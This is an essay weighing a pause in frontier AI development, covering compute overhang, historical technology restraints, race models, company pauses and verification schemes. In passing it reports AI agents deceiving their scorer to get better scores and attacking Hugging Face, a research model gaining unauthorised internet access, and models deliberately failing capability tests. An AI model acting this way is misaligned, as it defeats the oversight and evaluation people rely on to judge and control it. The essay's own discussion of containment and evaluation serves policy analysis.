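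This argument was good in 2023, as Amodei also thinks, but it is weaker today. During a pause, researchers would still have agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, and they have hardly begun to study how groups of such agents behave. The attack is also evidence against Belrose's optimism about alignment. Belrose expected training to remove secret schemes almost automatically, because a scheme does not help a model earn good ratings from people. But the agents at OpenAI treated deceiving the scorer as a way to get a better score.

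If safety research needs strong models, a pause should come late. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most in the first weeks or months after they have a system capable of superhuman work, when they can study the system itself and use it to help them. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year and then slow. So in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then hold it back from general use for a few months or years.

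*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, finds that a pause can backfire if it starts too late. The paper models the period between an AI that can do all of software engineering and one that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI for good. Both figures are judgements that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that starts after about month 13 raises it.

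Bostrom and Gan disagree because they assume the danger arises at different stages. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe happens at launch, so a finished system is harmless until then. In Gan's, every month of running a powerful model carries some danger, and the danger is greater for stronger models. The Hugging Face attack supports Gan's assumption, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. Late delays can still be worthwhile in Gan's model if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

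### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused advances, such as better algorithms or cheaper chips, that builds up during a pause and goes into use all at once when the pause ends. Critics of the 2023 letter emphasized this risk. According to *Pause For Thought*, a survey of that debate, they argued that gradual progress lets developers find and fix problems in fairly simple systems, and that a pause would replace it with sudden progress.

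Belrose worried mostly about chips. Their performance per dollar had been doubling every two and a half years, which would mean a 16-fold gain over a ten-year pause. Algorithms improve much faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. To see how much ability extra compute adds by itself, they compared models within three Llama families, because Meta had used the same methods at different sizes within each family. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better algorithms. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

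If large training runs stopped for two years while research continued with small experiments, algorithms improving sixfold a year would improve 36-fold. The first large run after the pause would then get as much out of its chips as a run 36 times the size would have before it. If research stopped too, the only gain would come from cheaper hardware, which improves about 1.3-fold a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That report uses an older estimate of threefold a year for algorithms, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

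| What continues during a two-year pause | Yearly gain | Jump at the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Research, at the low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| Research, at the older estimate | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Research, at the central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 36-fold |
| Only improvements in hardware | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on the Llama family. Their data end in 2025, before much of the acceleration that METR reported, so the true figure may now be higher. But research would probably go more slowly without large runs, since some ideas that work on small models fail on big ones.

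A 36-fold jump in efficiency is also a smaller jump in ability than it sounds. On Ho and colleagues' scale, better algorithms alone add about 0.3 points a year, and the best models had been gaining 0.55. Two years of saved-up algorithms would add 0.6 points, which is about 13 months of ordinary progress, or a little more than the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If companies also kept buying chips, and the largest training run could grow fivefold for each year of the pause, in line with the past trend, the total would be about 1.1 points, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. So on these figures, the worst case is that models end up about where they would have been without the pause. People would then face two years of change within months, without having had time to get used to the models in between.

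The objections about overhang and lost benefits partly weaken each other. A dangerous jump in capabilities would happen only if developers caught up quickly after a pause, and in that case patients would wait less time for the benefits than the pause lasted.

In Gan's model, the quick catch-up makes people safer. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, the company spends less time at each dangerous level of ability afterwards, which accounts for the 4.7 points. But Gan assumes that the danger of advancing depends on how far a company advances, not how fast. If going twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous per month, the catch-up could raise the risk.

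A government could also end the pause in steps. If algorithms had improved 36-fold, it could first limit training runs to one thirty-sixth of their old size, which would produce models about as strong as the last ones before the pause. It could then raise the limit slowly. Belrose doubts that politicians would manage such a careful schedule. They would also need to know how much algorithms had improved, and the rate is too uncertain to be a good basis for a limit, since it might be anywhere from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year.

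### Power in the firms already ahead

David Sacks, an investor who was Donald Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture. He argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open models. In the exchange Kahn describes, Sacks called an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that a regulator would handicap the United States against China. He said Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

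Sacks doesn't object to a company slowing itself down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told both companies to go ahead without asking for anything in return. He would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. That works for harms a company can pay for, but the threat of a lawsuit means little if the harm would destroy the company and kill everyone.

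Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of these rules exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. He agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but thinks this is because training and running it takes a huge amount of compute. Kahn adds that large restaurant chains also find regulation easier to bear than small ones do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. But a restaurant can open without the billions of dollars' worth of chips that leading AI companies need, so a rule that would hardly affect restaurants could matter a good deal in an industry with only a few leaders.

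Whether a delay helps the leading companies depends on what it stops. A limit on the size of training runs restricts them first, as the 2023 proposal would have restricted OpenAI. An approval process is easier for large companies to afford, because they can spread its costs over more customers. Delaying only the release of models may favour the leaders most, because they can keep using their best models internally while everyone else waits. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where the public sees less of it and the risk of an AI-assisted coup may be higher.

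### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

In November 2026, on the panel where Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak said that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin reported. Belrose had made a similar objection three years earlier, arguing that even if every country agreed to a pause, the world authority needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny more likely, which would itself be a catastrophe.

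At first a pause would need little surveillance, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But training a dangerous model would get cheaper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute over time. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 3.9-fold each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $110,000 after five years, and inspectors would have to watch universities and small businesses as well as a few giant data centres.

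A pause might also never end, even if nobody planned that. Bostrom describes how, whenever the end date arrives, waiting a little longer could seem safer to the people in charge, who have little personal reason to hurry if they are neither old nor ill. Their successors could then reason the same way.

Short and limited pauses carry much less of this danger. Bostrom would most like a leading company to use some of its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up, though he thinks current leads are only a few months. He also sees some promise in an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

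Longer pauses force a choice between risking an overhang and risking surveillance. If research continues, better algorithms accumulate and training takes less computing power, so inspectors have to monitor more and more computers. Stopping research would prevent most of that, but inspectors would then have to watch what researchers write and test on ordinary computers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips in a data centre.

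## Have other technologies been halted or held back?

Some opponents of a pause think it is impossible as well as harmful. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. Its main evidence is that isolated societies converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and standing armies. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport.

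*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, gives a longer list of exceptions, with about ten areas in which worries about safety or ethics seem to have slowed valuable work. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and much of medicine. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while 500,000 people a year were dying of it. Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

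Penicillin was held back by neglect, which does not apply to AI. The other cases on the list refute the idea that valuable technologies always go ahead at full speed. They are weaker evidence that anyone can stop a technology with rich and eager backers, and judging that requires looking at how particular stops worked.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course Mertz attended, feared that a cancer-causing gene might spread among people, and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg held off, but other researchers went ahead with similar techniques, and by the summer of 1973 they had gotten bacteria to copy genes from other organisms.

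In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking for a moratorium. According to *Trust in Science*, a paper comparing this episode with later arguments over gene editing, the letter covered two types of experiment: adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to DNA that copies itself, and joining such DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but they all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

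The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and decided that the work should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976. The riskiest permitted experiments needed airlocks and showers on exit, and some required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for most of this research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money. It relaxed the rules as experience showed the dangers were small. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments since then and no documented harm to public health.

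Berg doubted that the same method would work on newer controversies. In 1974 the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves, and they settled the matter before an entrenched opposition formed. Later disputes involved more economic self-interest and deeper moral disagreement.

Money was already involved during the moratorium. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, founded Genentech in 1976. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. So the moratorium held for a few months among academics who mostly had one funder, and discipline weakened once there were products to sell. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* resemble Berg's group in warning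 about their own work, but their industry has long had products to sell.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012. It covered work that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and experiments with live strains that already did. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier admitted the researchers were worried about the government stepping in.

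The 60-day pause lasted a year. In October the researchers' leaders argued for resuming the work in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, and in January 2013 the group declared the pause over. According to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*, Kawaoka argued that nature posed the risk anyway, because the ferret strain had needed only nine mutations and two of them were already circulating in wild viruses. The US government published its rules for funding such work in February. One rule allowed funding only if the altered virus could evolve naturally, so that laboratories would not create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

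The people whose work was in question decided when the pause began, what it covered and when it ended. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had the same weakness.

The government imposed the next pause after federal laboratories in 2014 mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. On 17 October that year the White House halted federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the pause was to end once a new policy was adopted, and that it had an exception for work urgently necessary for public health or national security. It ended on 19 December 2017, when a review by the health department replaced it (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause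 for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).

In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new and harmful properties. In the summer of 2026 the White House barred federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网, lists work on mirror life among them. Mirror life means hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which could in theory threaten all life on Earth. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for five years. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 also remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, although it spreads slowly and is treatable. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the policy could be both too loose and too strict.

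Anyone drafting a pause in AI would have the same trouble with definitions and would lack the main means of enforcement. These American rules all worked through grants, so they did not bind privately funded laboratories, and extending the 2026 policy to those laboratories would take an act of Congress. Companies pay for frontier AI themselves, so a government cannot stop it by withholding grants.

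### Cloned and edited babies

Human cloning once looked inevitable too. Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine *WIRED* regularly presented it as the future. One contributor, Microsoft's chief technology officer Nathan Myhrvold, called the fear of clones a form of racism. Twenty-five years later, cloned people are still not part of ordinary life. Grace finds the case striking because countries with very different cultures held back without an explicit agreement, even though, in Grace's view, the technology could have made them more competitive.

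Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on. Scientists responded to it much as they had to recombinant DNA, with informal talks, a published call to refrain from some uses, and then a large conference. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

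He Jiankui's case shows both the strength and the weakness of such a norm. China punished him instead of celebrating a national first, but only after the edited children were born. The norm restricted use, but researchers in several countries could still edit embryos in a dish, so the skills and tools remained available to anyone prepared to break the rule. The harm from that one breach was confined to a few children. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that the risk of most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a restraint on AI would have to work better than the one on edited babies did.

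### Nuclear power and geoengineering

Civil nuclear power is the largest case, and the one in which people gave up the most. Opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. According to the nuclear study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), some countries bear net costs of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, to do without nuclear power. France kept building reactors, so the restraint was never worldwide. It may also have been a mistake, and AI Impacts' overview calls public support for the present safety regime "gravely mistaken".

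These limits on use also slowed the technology itself. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut construction costs by the same fraction. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. In the United States, safety oversight raised construction costs about tenfold. Limits on releasing AI might slow the technology less, because developers can keep learning from internal use.

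Geoengineering is a rare case in which opposition stopped much of the research itself. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet for $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to the geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Nobody has shown that the risks are small, partly because most climate scientists oppose the research and campaigners fight individual experiments. Large countries hold back because they lack that evidence. The taboo on research depended on the field being small, with a few prestigious members. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, though field experiments still met resistance.

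### What the lasting restraints share

The cases differ in how many people had to hold back, how easily others could see what they were doing, how much anyone stood to earn, and how widely people feared the technology. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Case | What stopped | Few actors? | Visible activity? | Small private gain? | Shared fear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some research | Yes | Partly | At first | Yes, briefly |
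| H5N1 transmission, 2012–13 | Some research | Yes | Partly | Yes | Disputed |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Public money for some research | Yes | Yes, in grant applications | Yes | Disputed |
| Cloned or edited babies | Use | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Use, which slowed progress | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Geoengineering | Use and much research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
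| Frontier AI in 2026 | Some training, for weeks | Yes, for now | Partly | No | Partly |

The scientists' pauses involved few people but ended within about a year. The restraints that lasted for decades had a widely shared fear behind them, and nobody would obviously have got rich by ignoring it. Institutions also maintained many of them. Ethics boards, for example, have kept human challenge trials rare. In these trials researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and they might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts attributes the boards' caution to people blaming regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but hardly ever for refusing something that would have gone well.

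Few actors are developing frontier AI so far, though more could join as training gets cheaper. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators find it much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop its spread once it exists. That favours stopping the next generation of models over trying to recall the present one.

AI development is only partly visible. A nuclear reactor is unmistakable from early in its construction, but AI Impacts doubts that an outsider could easily tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Algorithms are even harder to observe. *The Closing Window* (2026), which sets out what governments would need in order to restrain AI, therefore proposes restricting some research as well as gathering chips into monitored data centres.

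AI differs most from the precedents in its potential for private gain. AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is over who could have captured the benefits. Owners of nuclear plants, for example, do not get rich from the cleaner air. AI raises no such doubt. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI by early 2023.

Grace uses a simple game to show why a shared fear matters. Two rivals each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. A lone builder takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 and nobody wins anything. If your rival holds back, building is worth

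10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*

and holding back is worth nothing, so building pays only if *p* is below 45 percent. If your rival builds, you lose 1 + 10*p* by building too and 10 by holding back, so building pays if *p* is below 90 percent. Between the two thresholds, each side does best by copying the other. Above 90 percent neither would build, even without a treaty. Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented, and different ones would move the thresholds. The difficulty for AI is that the players disagree about *p*. Someone as unworried as LeCun will build whatever a frightened rival does.

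The Hugging Face attack may bring opinions on AI closer together. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left men with syphilis untreated. But nobody can reliably control how people react to such events. Much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to have no reactors at all, though it was a good argument for making them safer.

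Mechanize thinks nuclear power is the wrong comparison, because countries could give it up and use coal, oil and gas to do nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. One early effort was the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. It would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites researchers who concluded from this failure that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

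Drago answers that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it for years. That is true, but a substitute for the most capable AI would have to be nearly as useful and less dangerous, and nobody has one yet. Mechanize's objection is therefore serious against a permanent ban. It is much weaker against a pause, because Mechanize concedes that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible".

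## Could a halt hold among rival companies and countries?

Experts doubt that any AI company can credibly slow down alone (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Countries are in much the same position. Whether a halt could last depends largely on how close the rivals are and whether anyone can check what they are doing.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would give up for speed in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes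 a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a team that drops its precautions can overtake a much more skilled one.

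Take two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The cut pays, so the team makes it. The rival reasons in the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the cost. With *n* teams, that happens at

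*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Here it gives 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, a half chance of winning times a half chance that its AI works. If both had stayed at total safety, each could have expected 0.5. They would both gain from an agreement, but each would also gain by secretly breaking it.

Armstrong and colleagues derived longer formulas for teams that know more. The table applies them to the two-team case and some variations on it.

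| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Skill matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

*Chance that the race ends in disaster*

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when caution will lose them the race. A team that knows it is weak has the most to gain from cutting corners. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, capped at 1. If *e* is 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. But when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that did not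 need to take risks.

The percentages depend on invented inputs, so they don't measure the real chance of disaster. The model also has a single finish line, whereas AI companies release one system after another and can learn from accidents. The model is still useful for thinking about agreements. Companies publish benchmark scores, so today's industry is closest to the right-hand column, where a small lead leaves little room for caution.

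It also points to a difficulty with inspection. An inspector who publishes everything tells each company more about its rivals, which can make them race harder if the agreement breaks down. An inspector can avoid most of this problem by seeing everything but reporting only whether a company has complied. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic was a partial example of this approach, but secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust the result.

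### What companies have stopped on their own

Amodei believes that companies can also compete to be careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers that a bad bargain, because Anthropic's own safety standard is still "woefully inadequate" and a company can set an example from second place.

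Since August 2026, two companies have gone further than setting an example and have stopped some of their own work.

| Stop | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment; its largest planned run stayed on hold | Smaller training runs, testing, existing products |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Existing products and the launch of new ones |
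| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | The main training run for its next generation of models | Safety and security work, existing products |

OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September was long enough for some useful repairs. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

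The pause did not interrupt OpenAI's business. On 29 September, while it was in effect, the company held its annual developers' event and unveiled a personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

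Anthropic's delay is unusual because no accident prompted it. The company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights against theft and improve the model's alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Constantin (2026) lists other changes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers to detect misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones.

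*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. Anthropic took this risk less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when new investors might have wanted speed. Its rivals showed no sign of waiting. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement with a leap in its Gemini models.

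These stops show that companies can pause despite competition. They are weak evidence that a longer pause would hold, because neither company has yet had to stay stopped while a rival overtook it. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company made a sacrifice or would have changed its schedule anyway. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, and sometimes does it because it is forced to in ways that are not obvious.

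The US government has also kept American companies' models from customers. According to Nolan, in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government acted with few rules and little transparency. However, an order about release does not prevent a company from training its next model.

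### Checking chips and data centres

Inspectors would probably start with hardware, because a large training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced AI chips, and inspectors could use its records to estimate how many exist. They could then visit data centres, count the chips, and look for any that are missing. Satellite images and power use would help them find large secret sites.

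Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training. The developer would later give a record of the run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results match the snapshots. A developer that had secretly run a larger job would have to account for the missing chip time. Companies would need to trust the inspectors with some of their most valuable secrets, or the inspectors would have to run the checks on sealed machines inside the company.

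A complete stop is much easier to verify than a slowdown, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off. This is a reason to halt large training runs rather than adopt the more moderate policy of slowing them. But a data centre that serves millions of customers cannot switch off, so inspectors would usually have to tell whether its chips were training models or serving customers.

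### People inside the companies

Hardware checks reveal little about better algorithms or how staff use a new model. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. They would check on safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

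An evaluator with an employee's access could notice that a "small experiment" was really the start of a frontier training run, or that staff were using a model during its waiting period. An outside auditor who sees only documents the company prepares would probably miss both. But an evaluator whom the company has invited in, and can ask to leave, is in a weaker position than a bank supervisor, who works for an authority that can punish the bank. The companies would also have to let evaluators tell rivals about a breach, or the rivals could not rely on the evaluators.

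In an agreement between countries, both sides would have to accept the evaluators. Many officials would suspect an American non-profit inside a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese team inside OpenAI, of spying. Chips and data centres are therefore a more promising basis for an international agreement, while embedded evaluators suit an agreement among companies in one country.

### Limits on compute

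An agreement also needs a limit on what developers may do. The obvious choice is a cap on the compute used in a single training run, since inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, which California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model.

A threshold of 10^26 training operations no longer separates frontier models from the rest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. A pause on runs above the threshold would not have applied to most of that year's Claude models.

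Better algorithms explain much of this, and Kaplan thinks they account for most of the recent gains in ability. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A cap meant to hold ability constant would have to fall just as fast, and nobody knows the rate precisely.

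Capping all the compute a company uses for research and training could still be useful, because it would restrict small experiments as well as large runs. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The cap would require more inspection, though, and companies could keep arguing over which work counts as research.

### Limits on measured ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limit would rise over time, but a company could pass each level only by showing that its safeguards were adequate. Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

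To calculate it, testers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. For *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (where *n* = *N*),

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives the right piece a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, its perplexity over the two is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

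A limit on perplexity has two advantages over a compute cap. Perplexity falls when a company finds a better algorithm, even if it uses no more chips. It also changes smoothly, so a regulator could see a model approaching the limit during the main training run, before anyone trains it to act as an agent. Testers would need a shared set of secret texts and a common way of dividing them into pieces, because perplexity per piece depends on how long the pieces are.

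Kaplan replied four days later. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving the model's predictions and train it harder on tasks instead, so the model's coding and hacking skills would keep growing while its perplexity stayed the same.

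The last objection is the most serious. Agents get many of their skills from reinforcement learning, and predicting text well was not what made the agents that attacked Hugging Face dangerous. A company can also game the test more easily when it wants a bad score. It could leave certain kinds of text out of the training data, or adjust the model until it predicts the test texts poorly but otherwise works as well as before. A perplexity limit might work as one alarm alongside tests of hacking and research skills, but a company could deliberately fail those tests too, and embedded evaluators would be needed to catch it.

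### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants limits that would halt progress altogether. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI systems. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twenty times the proposed limit.

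Under the treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022, would have to sit in a monitored facility. This threshold fits the treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations fairly well. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the limit. Somebody with an unregistered cluster just below the threshold would therefore have to join many such clusters together to reach the training limit in a practical amount of time.

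MIRI's treaty sets compute limits far below 10^26 operations because MIRI expects algorithms to improve. If they became six times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations would be as effective in about two and a half years as a run of 10^26 is today. The treaty therefore also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This closes the gap left by a compute cap alone, but it raises the problem of intrusive surveillance again.

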